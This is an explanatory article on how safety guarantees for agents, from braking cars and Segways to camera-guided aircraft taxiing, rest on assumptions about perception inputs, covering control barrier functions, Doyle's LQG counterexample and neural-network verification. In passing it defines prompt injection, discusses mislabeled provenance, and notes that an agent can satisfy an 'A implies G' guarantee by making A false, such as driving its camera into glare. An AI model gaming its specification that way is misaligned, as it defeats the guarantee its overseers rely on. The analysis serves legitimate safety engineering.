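# How safety guarantees for AI agents depend on assumptions about their inputs

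## What a guarantee assumes about an agent's inputs

An agent is a system that takes in inputs and chooses actions. Warehouse robots and self-driving cars are agents, and so is a language model that can search the web and send email on someone's behalf. When engineers argue that an agent is safe, they prove a theorem about it or measure its behavior in tests. The result is a guarantee, which is a claim that the agent meets a safety requirement whenever certain conditions hold. Some of these conditions are about machinery, such as the brakes working. Others are about the information that the agent's sensors, tools and documents will deliver to it. Conditions about information are easy to overlook because an author can assume accurate inputs without saying so.

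The state is the actual situation, such as a car being 52 m from a stopped truck. The observation is the information the agent receives about the state, such as a sensor reading of 54 m. A perception channel is any route by which such information reaches the agent. Cameras and lasers are perception channels, but so are a software tool's output, a retrieved web page and a sentence in a language model's prompt, because each carries information about the world that may be wrong.

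The agent acts on the observation, the action changes the state, and the new state produces the next observation. In this cycle, called a closed loop, a small sensing error can lead to larger ones. If a car misjudges its position in the lane by 20 cm, it steers slightly off center. Its camera then films the road from an unfamiliar angle, which may make the next estimate worse.

### The general form of a guarantee

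Write xₜ for the state at step t and yₜ for the observation. For each state x, let H(x) be the set of observations that the channel may deliver when x is the true state, and let S be the set of safe states. A typical guarantee then has this shape:

> If the system starts in an allowed state, the environment behaves as the model describes, and yₜ lies in H(xₜ) at every step t, then xₜ lies in S at every step t.

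The part about H is the channel assumption. A test result also depends on such an assumption, though people rarely state it. For example, a car that drove 10,000 km without a collision did so with the inputs it received on those roads.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, split the proof of such a claim into two tasks. (A perception contract is their version of H, and they use it for aircraft that land by camera.) One task is to show that the real perception module produces only observations inside H(x), in every environment of interest. The other is to remove the module from the model and prove that the system stays safe when any observation in H(x) can arrive at each step. The real system is then safe because its observations are among those the proof covers. The split is practical because a vehicle's dynamics come as equations, whereas the neural networks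 that interpret its camera images are too complex for verification tools, so engineers can only sample their outputs.

The main design choice is how large to make H. If H(x) contains every conceivable observation, the channel assumption is always true, but the designer has to prove that the agent is safe even when its observations carry no information about x. The proof is easiest when H(x) contains only the perfectly accurate observation, but no real sensor satisfies that assumption.

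Any such proof is about a model, and the assumptions connect the model to a real machine. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) expresses this connection as a formula in which the machine has a property if the model has it and the assumptions are true of that machine in its surroundings. The survey covers 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance from 2014 to 2024, and extracts 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from them. Safety was the most common guarantee, but only 8.5% of the labels attached to assumptions concerned sensing or perception, compared with 53.8% for modeling.

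That figure covers only the assumptions that papers state, and it is probably somewhat low even for those. According to the survey, a broad label such as "system abstraction" may have absorbed some sensing assumptions, and the search terms favored modeling work over perception work. Still, perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the support for safety guarantees than for performance guarantees. This is odd, since missing an obstacle is a familiar cause of vehicle crashes.

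### Assume-guarantee reasoning

The logic of these conditional claims comes from computer science, where engineers wanted to verify large systems one part at a time. In assume-guarantee reasoning, each component's specification states what the component may assume about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) gives the example of a circuit that expects every input line to carry a 0 or a 1. If one line carries a voltage level of 1/2, the output may fall outside its intended range. Demanding a correct output in that case would be unreasonable, so the specification has to assume that such inputs don't occur. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) still uses this format, defining a contract as a pair (A, G), which a component fulfills if A ⇒ G ("A implies G") is true of it.

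One component's guarantee can serve as another's assumption. If a sensor's maker guarantees an error of at most 3 m, the designer of the braking software can assume that limit without examining how the sensor works. In a closed loop, though, the guarantees depend on each other, which makes the reasoning look circular. A lane-keeping controller keeps the car in its lane provided the camera's estimates are good, and the estimates are good provided the car is in its lane, because engineers trained the camera software on views from within the lane.

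Abadi and Lamport worked out when this kind of circular reasoning is valid. For example, two variables, c and d, both start at 0. One program keeps copying d into c, and another keeps copying c into d. Each program keeps its own variable at 0 as long as the other variable stays at 0. Both variables therefore stay at 0 forever, since neither can be the first to change. The same reasoning fails for the guarantee that each program's variable will eventually be 1 if the other variable eventually is. Both programs meet this guarantee, because if one variable became 1 and stayed there, the other would follow, but neither variable ever becomes 1 because both start at 0 and the programs only copy.

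The circular argument works for what computer scientists call safety properties, which are requirements that can only be broken at a definite moment, such as "never leave the lane." Each guarantee must also outlast its assumption, which here means that the controller may fail only after the camera has failed.

A guarantee of the form "if the assumption holds, the system behaves correctly" is true whenever the assumption is false, whatever the system does. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014), a paper on building controllers automatically from specifications, shows this as a two-by-two grid of whether the assumption holds and whether the system does what it should. Only one cell counts as an error, the one where the assumption holds and the system misbehaves. Abadi and Plotkin make the same point in *A Logical View of Composition*, writing that a system's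 obligations "are void when the environment operates incorrectly". A false assumption does not determine whether the agent is dangerous. The agent may crash, or it may carry on safely, through luck or because its designers left a margin for error.

Bloem and colleagues regard this freedom as a design defect. They describe a flight control system that must work as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If 100 arrive, software generated automatically from the bare implication may stop serving every plane and still meet its specification. Operators would prefer slightly slower service, or one plane turned away. They also point out that a coach who promises to win provided no player gets injured can keep the promise by injuring a player. Similarly, an agent can satisfy "A implies G" by making the assumption A false, for instance by driving its own camera into glare.

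### A braking car in fog

Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) toward a stationary obstacle and can brake at 5 m/s². It needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 m to stop. Its distance sensor may read up to 3 m too long, so the designer makes the car brake fully once the reading falls to 43 m, when the true distance is at least 40 m. If x is the true distance, H(x) contains every reading up to x + 3. H(x) needs no lower limit, because readings that are too short only make the car stop early.

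In fog, the sensor overestimates the distance by 8 m. The car brakes at a reading of 43 m, as designed, but the obstacle is 35 m away. It hits the obstacle at √(20² − 2 × 5 × 35) = √50, or about 7 m/s. The proof is still correct, but it no longer applies because the reading x + 8 lies outside H(x).

Whether the car crashes depends on facts the guarantee leaves out. If 5 m/s² was a cautious figure and the brakes can slow the car at 6 m/s², it stops in 33.3 m, with 1.7 m to spare, even though the sensor error is the same.

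The same arithmetic gives the kind of fallback Bloem and colleagues want, where a small violation of the assumption leads to only a small violation of the guarantee. If the reading is b meters too long, and b is more than 3, the impact speed is √(10 × (b − 3)) m/s. The designer can add a weaker guarantee that any impact will be slower than about 7 m/s as long as the error stays below 8 m. The first meter beyond the bound adds the most speed, since an error of 4 m already means an impact at 3.2 m/s.

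The figure of 43 m depends on another channel assumption, that readings arrive without a gap. Many lidars, which measure distance by timing laser pulses, run at 10 scans per second. At 20 m/s the car covers 2 m between scans, so the designer should have the car brake at a reading of 45 m.

The fog in the example is invented, but measurements suggest that an extra 5 m of error is modest. In *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?*, Li, Duthon and colleagues (2020) tested a lidar with a nominal accuracy of 5 cm in a fog chamber. Its error grew as visibility fell, and was larger for distant targets and dull surfaces. H(x) therefore has to widen with distance and in worse weather, so a single number on a data sheet is not enough to define it.

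Walz, Ramazzina and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Modal Benchmark for Long-Range Depth Evaluation in Adverse Weather Conditions*, measured depth errors in a 200 m chamber, in clear air and in fog. Under daytime lighting, fog raised the mean error of a method that combines lidar with a camera from 2.75 m to 36.05 m, and that of a pair of ordinary cameras from 5.11 m to 16.02 m. A pair of gated cameras did best in fog, with an error of 5.41 m, up from 2.42 m in clear air. Gated cameras time their exposure to the return of their own light pulses, which cuts out much of the glare from droplets.

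These figures are averages that treat overestimates and underestimates alike, so they are weak evidence about the kind of bound the braking car needs. The method with a mean error of 2.75 m had a root-mean-square error, which gives large misses more weight, of 6.84 m in clear air, so many individual errors must have been well above a 3 m limit. According to *The foggy effect of egocentric distance in a nonverbal paradigm*, researchers typically think that human drivers overestimate distance in fog, which is also the dangerous direction of error for the braking car.

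### Five kinds of channel assumption

The braking car relies on bounded error, a limit on how far the observation can be from the truth. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* gives the example of a driver whose speedometer is never off by more than 5 miles per hour, who can avoid speeding by keeping the needle 5 below the limit. The assumption is strong because it allows no exceptions, and it supports the equally strong conclusion that this driver will never speed.

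When engineers can't justify a hard limit on the inputs, they often assume a stable distribution instead, meaning that the inputs in use follow the same statistical pattern as those used to train, calibrate or test the system. For example, a pedestrian detector tested on daytime streets should work on daytime streets. The resulting guarantee is probabilistic, and Li and colleagues recommend in their survey reporting it with two numbers: the confidence that the calibration data were not misleading by chance, and the share of runs in which the agent will meet its requirement if they were not.

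A designer can also assume that only a limited number of sources are corrupted. If an aircraft has three altimeters and at most one is wrong, the middle reading is either correct or between two correct readings, no matter how far off the wrong one is. In a variant from the survey, which concerns missing data, the safety proof for one controller holds only if at most k of any m consecutive measurements fail to arrive.

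Correct provenance is the assumption that information is labeled with its true source. Suppose an email assistant carries out only instructions labeled "from the user". Its safety then depends on that label never being attached to text that a stranger wrote. The label has to be correct whether or not the content of the message is true.

Finally, an agent may depend on a true description of its situation. Suppose an operator tells a software agent that the database it is about to clear out is a disposable copy. If it is actually the live customer database, deleting everything is a disaster, even though every tool worked and every query returned accurate data. None of the survey's 14 categories of assumption covers provenance or what operators tell a system about its surroundings. This gap is unsurprising, since the literature it covers is about physical machines and it left out security research.

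### How the assumptions fail

The simplest failure is noise beyond the bound, when the sensor works as built but its error is larger than its makers allowed for. A fault is a breakdown, such as a stuck altimeter or a loose camera mount. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs in use and those on which engineers trained, calibrated or tested the system, and it can arise in ordinary conditions such as cloudy weather. In *Evaluation of Metric Monocular Depth Estimation Models Under Adverse Weather Conditions*, Khalefa, Souza and El-Sheimy (2026) tested a model that estimates distance from a single image and that its developers had tuned on mostly daytime driving scenes. In cloud, as well as in rain and fog, which are hard for any camera, the model's estimates were within 25% of the true distance for fewer than 10% of pixels. It did better on sunny images from the same collection.

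In an attack, somebody chooses the input to cause harm. Error rates from ordinary data are a poor guide to attacks, since an attacker looks for the rare input that does the damage. For language agents, the best-known attack is prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material the agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. Misinformation is a false statement that arrives through a working channel. It doesn't require an attacker, and may come from an operator who sincerely but wrongly believes that the database is a copy.

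A reading that is 8 m too long could come from fog, a loose mount or a hostile laser, and the remedy depends on the cause. A wider error bound handles noise. Extra sensors handle a fault, but only if they fail independently. Three identical cameras in the same fog bank will probably all be wrong together, so the assumption that at most one of the three fails is false just when the designer needs it. Neither remedy helps with misinformation, because the channel has accurately delivered somebody's mistake.

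A monitor, a component that checks during operation whether an assumption still holds, can help an agent notice when the assumption fails, but monitors can fail too. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator, concerns crashes of Teslas whose driving software relied on cameras and included a check for degraded vision. In the crashes the regulator reviewed, the software either did not detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before the impact.

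## A robot that knows its position only approximately

The braking car senses one distance and makes one decision. Most robots instead adjust their motion many times a second, using an estimate of their own position and speed. Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, showed that a controller that is robust under perfect information can lose nearly all of its robustness when it relies on an estimate, even a good one.

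### Doyle's counterexample

These controllers come from linear-quadratic design. The engineer models the machine with linear equations, chooses how to weigh squared deviations from the target against squared control effort, and computes the controller that minimizes the total. If this controller sees the full state, it tolerates large errors in the model. Engineers express this tolerance as stability margins. The gain margin is the range of factors by which the actuators' real strength can differ from the modeled strength before the machine becomes unstable. The phase margin is the extra lag the control loop can absorb, measured as a fraction of an oscillation cycle. *Control System Design*, by Bernhardsson and Åström, gives the classic figures, a gain margin from 1/2 to infinity and a phase margin of 60 degrees, or a sixth of a cycle. With that gain margin, the machine would still settle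 if a motor pushed ten times as hard as the model predicts.

Few machines measure their full state, so engineers add a Kalman filter to estimate it. The filter uses a model of the machine to predict the next state from the commands, then corrects the prediction after each noisy measurement. The filter and controller together are called linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, which is optimal when the noise is Gaussian and the model is correct. Doyle showed that LQG control has no guaranteed stability margins.

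The counterexample has two state variables and a sensor that measures only the first:

> ẋ₁ = x₁ + x₂ + w
> ẋ₂ = x₂ + u + w
> y = x₁ + v

Here u is the command, w is a random disturbance of intensity σ, and v is sensor noise of intensity 1. The controller should minimize the total of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u² over time. The optimal command is −f times the sum of the estimates of x₁ and x₂, with f = 2 + √(4 + q). The Kalman filter corrects each estimate by d times the difference between the measured and predicted y, with d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

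Now let the real actuator be m times as strong as the model says, while the filter still uses m = 1. The real and estimated states together form a system of four variables, and its stability requires every coefficient of a certain polynomial to be positive. Two of the coefficients depend on m, which gives two conditions:

> d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0
> 1 + (1 − m)df > 0

The second condition means that m must stay below 1 + 1/(df). Since d and f both exceed 4, an actuator more than 6.25% too strong always makes the machine unstable. If q and σ are 10,000, then d and f are about 102, and the machine becomes unstable if the actuator is 0.01% too strong or, by the first condition, 1% too weak. Both limits approach 1 as q and σ grow, and Doyle remarked that engineers had often raised q and σ in the hope of making a design less sensitive.

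The sensor in this example behaves exactly as the designer assumed, but the filter uses the wrong actuator strength to predict the effect of each command. The error in its estimates therefore depends on the commands, which in turn depend on the estimates. The filter is part of the controller's perception channel, so an assumption about that channel can fail because the motor's strength differs from the value the filter uses.

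Doyle also pointed to a remedy, which engineers developed into loop transfer recovery. The designer tunes the filter for a large fictitious disturbance that enters at the same point as the command, which makes the filter rely less on its model and more on the measurements. In the counterexample with q = σ = 1, the original design tolerates values of m from 0.92 to 1.06. If the designer assumes a disturbance on the second variable only, with an intensity of a million, the range widens to 0.52 to 6.05. At an intensity of 10¹², it is 0.47 to 167, and the phase margin is 61.4 degrees, close to the 61.8 degrees of the controller that receives both variables directly. The location of the disturbance matters, because raising σ in the original equations, where w affects both variables equally, only makes the gain margin worse.

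The resulting filter is no longer optimal for the real noise and passes more of it on to the motors. Full recovery is also generally impossible for machines that first respond to a command by moving the wrong way, like a Segway, which has to roll backward a little before it can lean and drive forward. Doyle advised designers to test the margins of each design, since the theory no longer guarantees them.

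### Barrier functions

Stability margins concern whether a machine returns to its target, but safety often means something else, such as staying out of a region. Engineers handle this kind of requirement with a control barrier function, a function h of the state that is zero or positive on the safe set S and negative outside it. For a robot near a wall, h can be the distance to the wall.

For a large class of robots, the rate of change of h has the form A(x) + B(x)·u. A(x) is the part that comes from the robot's existing motion, and B(x) gives the effect of the command u. The barrier condition is

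> A(x) + B(x)·u ≥ −α(h(x)),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, for instance a constant times h. Far from the boundary h may fall quickly, closer in it may fall only slowly, and at the boundary it may not fall at all. A robot that starts in S and always obeys the condition stays in S. For h to qualify as a control barrier function, every safe state must have some command that meets the condition.

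The condition usually works as a safety filter. A person or an ordinary controller proposes a command, and the filter replaces it with the nearest command that meets the condition. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), a survey of the method, includes a demonstration on a Segway that must stay within 15 degrees of upright.

All of this assumes that the filter evaluates A, B and h at the true state. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) shows how to work with an estimate x̂ within a distance ε of the true state x. In the notation of the first section, H(x) is then a ball of radius ε around x.

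Write c(x, u) for A(x) + B(x)·u + α(h(x)). Safety requires c(x, u) ≥ 0, but the robot can compute only c(x̂, u). Suppose that moving the state by one unit changes A by at most L_A, B by at most L_B, and α(h) by at most L_α. (These numbers are called Lipschitz constants.) An error of up to ε then changes c by at most ε(L_A + L_α + L_B‖u‖), where ‖u‖ is the size of the command. The true condition is therefore sure to hold if

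> A(x̂) + B(x̂)·u + α(h(x̂)) ≥ ε(L_A + L_α + L_B‖u‖).

The term with L_A allows for the robot drifting toward danger faster than estimated, and the term with L_α allows for it being closer to the boundary than estimated. The last term grows with the size of the command, because a robot that misjudges its state may also misjudge what a command will do, and a forceful command makes that mistake more harmful. If ε is zero, the condition reduces to the original one. The bound may vary from one measurement to the next, and engineers usually derive it from test data.

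### The robot and the wall

Suppose a robot is at a distance x from a wall at x = 0 and sets its velocity directly, so that ẋ = u. Take h = x and α(h) = ah. Without a command the robot stands still, so A = 0, and a command has the same effect everywhere, so B = 1. L_A and L_B are then zero and L_α = a. If e is the assumed error bound, the robust condition becomes u ≥ −a(x_est − e). A robot that approaches the wall as fast as this allows uses

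> u = −a(x_est − e).

If the estimate is actually too long by e′, then x_est = x + e′ and the robot moves according to ẋ = −a(x − (e − e′)). It settles at x = e − e′.

Let a be 1 per second and the error bound e be 0.4 m. With an error of 0.4 m, the robot creeps up to x = 0 and stops there. With an error of 0.5 m, it settles 10 cm past x = 0. The guarantee has failed, but the robot overshoots only by the amount the error exceeds the bound. This is a minor violation if x = 0 is a line painted on the floor, but if it is a brick wall, the robot hits it at a(e′ − e), or 10 cm/s, where e′ is the actual error.

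The braking car in fog fared worse, since its impact speed rose most steeply just beyond the bound. The results differ because the car has momentum and needs distance to stop, whereas the robot in this model changes speed instantly and is already moving slowly when it reaches the wall.

The margin applies on every run, so the robot stops 40 cm short of the wall even when its estimate is exact. If the estimate is 40 cm too short, which the bound also permits, the robot stops 80 cm away and could not reliably press a button on the wall.

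### Tests on Segways and walking robots

Dean and colleagues tested their condition on a simulated Segway that had to keep its pitch angle and pitch rate within limits. In one test, they shifted the pitch reading by a constant 0.2 (presumably radians, so about 11 degrees). In another, a model trained on 800 labeled camera images estimated the Segway's position and pitch. In both tests, the Segway left the safe set with the standard filter but stayed inside it with the robust filter, which used ε = 0.2.

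The proof is rigorous, but it relies on measurements for both the error bound and the Lipschitz constants. The largest estimation error in the robust camera run was 0.201, slightly over the bound, so strictly the theorem did not cover that run. The Segway stayed safe because the condition has slack. The researchers estimated the Lipschitz constants from a grid of sampled states, which could miss a steep spot between grid points.

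A year later, Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) ran the first hardware test, described in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*. They drove a Segway at 1 m/s toward a wall of boxes, with a limit 2 m from the origin. An onboard camera supplied the position estimate, and they chose an error bound of 0.4 m after comparing such estimates with a motion-capture system. With the standard filter, the Segway crossed the limit after 6.7 seconds while its estimated position was still on the safe side. With the robust filter, both the estimated and the true position stayed within the limit. The paper shows one run with each filter, so the test demonstrates the method but doesn't measure its reliability.

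A fixed error bound has to cover the worst surroundings the robot will meet. In *Self-Supervised Online Learning for Safety-Critical Control using Stereo Vision*, Cosner, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) tried to learn the bound while the robot was operating. They gave a four-legged robot three cameras in a row. An object's shift between the two outer images should equal the sum of its shifts between neighboring images, so any mismatch reveals an error even when the true distances are unknown. The robot started about 1.3 m from each obstacle (a tree, a backpack, a chair and a glass window), walked toward it at 0.2 m/s, and was supposed to stop 33 cm away.

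With the standard filter, the robot walked into all four obstacles, because the cameras overestimated the distance at some point in every run. An error model trained beforehand on 6,000 sets of images kept the robot safe but made it stop too early. When the robot kept learning during the run, it came up to the 33 cm line, with some small violations that it then corrected. The exception was the window, where the estimated uncertainty was so large that the robot backed away. The method has no proof yet, and it can't detect an error if all the camera pairs agree on it.

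### When no command meets the condition

A large error bound can leave the robust filter with no command that meets all its conditions. Suppose the robot is between two walls and its center must stay within a strip 0.7 m wide, with the bound still 0.4 m and a still 1 per second. If the robot's estimate places it in the middle, the condition for the left wall requires it to move right at 5 cm/s or more, and the condition for the right wall requires it to move left at 5 cm/s or more. The same conflict arises at every position in any strip narrower than twice the bound.

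Standing still would be safe here. It fails the condition because the condition also covers positions within 0.4 m of the estimate that are inside the walls, where the robot can't be. So an unsatisfiable condition doesn't prove that the robot is in danger. It is more serious for an aircraft or a Segway, which can't simply stop.

Dean and colleagues derived when their condition has a solution, assuming commands can be arbitrarily large. At every estimate x̂, B(x̂) must be larger than εL_B, so that the command has more effect than its own uncertainty, or the robot's motion without any command must be safe with at least ε(L_A + L_α) to spare. One can read this as a specification for the sensor, since it gives the largest error the controller can tolerate in each state.

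When the condition has no solution, the software still has to output something. A common fix is a slack variable, which lets the filter violate the condition by an amount δ and adds a heavy penalty on δ to the optimization. The filter then always returns a command, but the safety proof no longer applies when δ is above zero. For the real Segway, Cosner and colleagues instead restricted the safe set to states from which a backup controller could bring the Segway into a region of stable balance within one second. This guarantees that a safe command exists when the state is known, but they left open whether one still exists for general systems once the error terms are added.

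Sometimes no command satisfies the robust condition even though a safe command exists. *A Duality-Based Optimization Formulation of Safe Control Design with State Uncertainties* (Tan, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a single state variable that has to stay between −1 and 1. The estimate is 1, and the true value lies somewhere from 0.95 to 1.05. B is zero at the estimate, so the 2020 condition requires the size of the command to be negative, which is impossible. Yet the command u = 2 satisfies the ordinary barrier condition at every possible true value.

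At 0.95, the command contributes −0.37 to c and the other terms contribute 0.46, so c is positive. At 1.05, the command contributes 0.43 and the other terms −0.10, so c is also positive. A method that takes the worst value of each part separately adds −0.37 to −0.10, gets −0.47 and rejects the command, although no single state produces both numbers. Tan and colleagues avoid this by treating the two parts as a pair that depends on the same unknown state. Their filter finds a command that works for all possible states whenever one exists, provided that a simple shape can describe the set of pairs exactly.

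### Filters from 2025 and 2026

The 2020 method does not always fail gradually, as it does at the wall. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, simulated the same one-variable system from a start at 1.3, slightly outside the safe set. When the estimation error exceeded a certain size, the measurement-robust controller let the state grow without limit. Without control, this system moves away from the safe set once the state is beyond 1.05, whereas the robot at the wall moves only when commanded.

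The alternative lets the safety guarantee weaken gradually as the estimation error grows. It replaces the error terms with γ₁‖B‖ + γ₂‖B‖², where the designer chooses the two positive constants, and treats a wrong estimate as if it were a wrong command. Up to some threshold of error, the robot stays in the original safe set. For larger errors, up to a second limit, it stays in an inflated set where h may be slightly negative, and γ₂ controls how fast that set grows. The designer can build the filter without assuming an error bound, but the safety claim depends on one, because the bound determines which of the two guarantees applies.

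The constants are hard to choose. In a simulated corridor, with both set to 2 and a small error, the robot stayed near the center line and hardly followed its assigned path. Very large constants can even reduce robustness, because tiny changes in the estimate then change the commands sharply. Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty*, therefore adjust the constants while a tracked robot is operating. Their software samples states around the current estimate, checks how much the command would vary among them, and picks the constants that keep the inflated set small.

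*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) compares several of these filters and adds two. The first takes the worst case over all possible states for everything except the effect of the command, which it evaluates at the estimated state. The proof can then fail in only one way, and the software can check after each calculation whether the chosen command is certainly safe. The second uses a neural network to imitate and then refine the first, and has no formal guarantee. The table shows the results of 1,000 runs per filter, in which a simulated quadrotor drone flew around an obstacle of 25 cm radius with position errors of up to 30 cm.

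| Filter | Collisions or other violations | Too slow to reach the goal | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard barrier condition | 17.7% | 0% | 0.47 ms |
| Fixed constants of 0.2 | 15.5% | 0% | 0.51 ms |
| Fixed constants of 1.0 | 3.8% | 0% | 0.59 ms |
| Constants adjusted during operation | 15.7% | 0% | 0.54 ms |
| One command safe for all possible states | 0% | 2.0% | 45.28 ms |
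| Worst case except for the command | 0% | 0% | 2.27 ms |
| Neural network version | 0% | 0% | 0.57 ms |

The method of Tan and colleagues, in the fifth row, was safe but sometimes got stuck in front of the obstacle. If the drone may be slightly left or right of the obstacle's center, no single command suits all its possible states, because swerving left suits some and swerving right suits the others. Adjusting the constants during operation did little better than the standard condition at this level of error, although it had no violations when the errors were at most 10 cm. The comparison leaves out the 2020 condition, which may have no solution at large errors.

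The same researchers ran ten trials per filter on a four-legged robot that had to pass two obstacles. The robot estimated its position from its own leg movements and underestimated the distance it had walked by up to 18%. The researchers also added a sideways error of 15 cm to the estimate. The robot avoided collisions in 7 of 10 trials with the standard filter and in all 10 with the neural network version. Ten trials without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of about one in four. The researchers had set the error bound to cover both the sideways error and the growing drift, so the channel assumption was true by design.

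Nobody can set the bound on the error of the position estimate that way when the estimate comes from a neural network and an attacker may alter the network's inputs. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) instead computes the bound while the robot operates. Verification software calculates how far the estimate could move if someone altered the input by up to a given amount, and the safety filter uses the result. The designer then has to assume a limit on how much the input can be altered, rather than on the error of the estimate.

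## Aircraft that taxi and land by camera

TaxiNet is an experimental neural network that Boeing built to guide an aircraft along a runway or taxiway using a single forward-facing camera on the right wing. From each image, the network estimates the aircraft's distance to the left or right of the centerline (the cross-track error) and the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centerline (the heading error). An ordinary controller converts these errors into a steering angle. Boeing's main requirement is that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the centerline.

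Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, give the steering rule for one version of the system as

> φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ,

where p is the estimated cross-track error and θ the estimated heading error. Suppose the estimate of p is always b meters too high and the estimate of θ is correct. The aircraft then settles on a straight course where the steering angle is zero, which is b meters away from the centerline. A constant error of 1.6 m therefore breaks Boeing's rule, however good the controller is.

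The designer of the braking car could write each reading as the true distance plus an error. Nobody can write a similar formula for TaxiNet's images, because the same position looks different depending on the sun, the clouds, the tire marks on the runway and the aircraft's own shadow. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) gives the example of an engineer who wants to specify "all images with a car that is 5 meters ahead". A person understands the phrase, but it doesn't define a set of pixel values. In the notation of the first section, H(x) exists but no one can write it down. Every proof about such a system therefore has to use a stand-in for the camera, and the channel assumption becomes the claim that the stand-in covers every image the real camera will deliver.

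### Searching a simulator for failures

The most direct stand-in is a flight simulator. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) connected TaxiNet to the simulator X-Plane and used a search tool called VerifAI to look for failures. For each run, VerifAI picks the starting position and heading, time of day, cloud type and amount of rain. TaxiNet then steers for 30 seconds. Because some runs started as far as 8 m from the centerline, the researchers relaxed Boeing's rule to require that the aircraft come within 1.5 m of the centerline in the first 10 seconds and stay there.

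TaxiNet met the relaxed rule in only 55.2% of more than 4,000 random runs, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1%. The Berkeley researchers who ran the search didn't know which images Boeing had used for training, so they inferred the causes from the pattern of failures. TaxiNet did badly in dim early-morning light. It also veered off where a second runway crosses the first, because the markings disappear there.

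The third weak spot was clear afternoons, when TaxiNet performed erratically even though the runway is bright and easy to see. The aircraft's shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. When the researchers switched off shadows in the simulator, the erratic performance disappeared. They then repeated the failed runs with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates, and the aircraft met the rule every time, so the controller was not at fault.

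Retraining helped a lot. With new training images, TaxiNet met the relaxed rule in 82% of runs and left the runway in 3.9%. A version trained on more evenly spread conditions met it in 83% of runs and left the runway in 0.6%, though it still couldn't handle the crossing. The test runs came from the same range of conditions as the new training images, so these figures hold only if real conditions follow the same pattern.

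This kind of search can prove that a system is unsafe, at least in the simulator, but not that it is safe. The conditions available to VerifAI did not include snow or a dirty lens, for example.

### Networks that draw the runway

Katz and colleagues wanted a result that covers every image in some set, including those no one has tried. They replaced the camera with a generative adversarial network (GAN), an image generator trained against a second network that learns to tell its pictures from real ones. The generator's four inputs are the aircraft's true cross-track error and heading, plus two numbers that represent everything else that can change the picture.

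The researchers trained the generator on 10,000 X-Plane images from a 200 m stretch of runway, shrunk to 8 by 16 gray pixels to suit a small version of TaxiNet. They then connected the generator's output to this small network's input. The combined network computes a steering angle from four numbers, so existing verification tools can analyze it, whereas 128 separate pixels would be too many inputs.

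The proof divides the possible positions and headings into small cells. For each cell, a tool computes the full range of steering angles that the combined network can produce, whatever the two extra numbers are. The researchers use this range to work out which cells the aircraft could reach next. If no chain of cells leads off the runway, the aircraft can't leave it. Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway, whose edges are 10 m from the centerline, and that it ends up near the center within a few seconds.

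This holds for every image that the generator can produce. To measure how much that covers, the researchers computed the distance from each training image to the closest image the generator can produce. The check is sensible, but it only compares the generator with its own training images. The two extra numbers mainly represent the aircraft's position along the runway, which determines how much of a centerline dash is visible. The researchers didn't design them to represent a shadow that moves during the afternoon, the condition that had caused errors in TaxiNet a year earlier.

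Proofs of this kind also tend to overestimate where the aircraft can go. The method computes the range of steering angles for a whole cell, then combines the most extreme angle with the most extreme position, even if the two never occur together. The robust barrier condition of 2020 had the same weakness. Rounding the result up to whole cells at each step increases the overestimate. Cai and colleagues reduced both errors by building the aircraft's equations of motion into the network and analyzing several steps at once. On the taxiing problem, the earlier method's final set of reachable states was 175% larger than theirs. An oversized set may overlap the runway's edge, which makes the proof fail even if the aircraft is safe.

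The newest stand-ins are world models, networks that learn to generate what an agent would observe in its environment. In 2025, Geng and colleagues published a deterministic world model for verification. It generates exactly one image for each state, which makes proofs easier but leaves out all variation in light and weather. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) adds a few inputs that each represent a physical quantity, such as lighting, and range over an interval. Engineers can then state which conditions a proof covers, which they can't do with a GAN because its extra inputs have no definite meaning.

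Their best world model had a pixel error of 0.032 on taxiing images not used in training, compared with 0.041 for the GAN that Katz and colleagues had verified, which had about the same number of parameters. However, their proofs concern a simulated car that brakes for an obstacle, with its possible distances and speeds divided into 10,000 cells. They didn't repeat the taxiing proof.

| Stand-in for the car's camera | Similarity to real frames (1 is perfect) | Cells proved safe | Cells with a failure | Undecided |
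|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, gray images, method of Cai and colleagues | 0.449 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Same GAN, method of Akinwande and colleagues | 0.449 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| World model, color images | 0.823 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The "real frames" here come from a driving simulator. The only complete analysis took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor, and it covered a generator that gets the average brightness right but loses the structure of the scene. The color analysis was unfinished after 550 hours.

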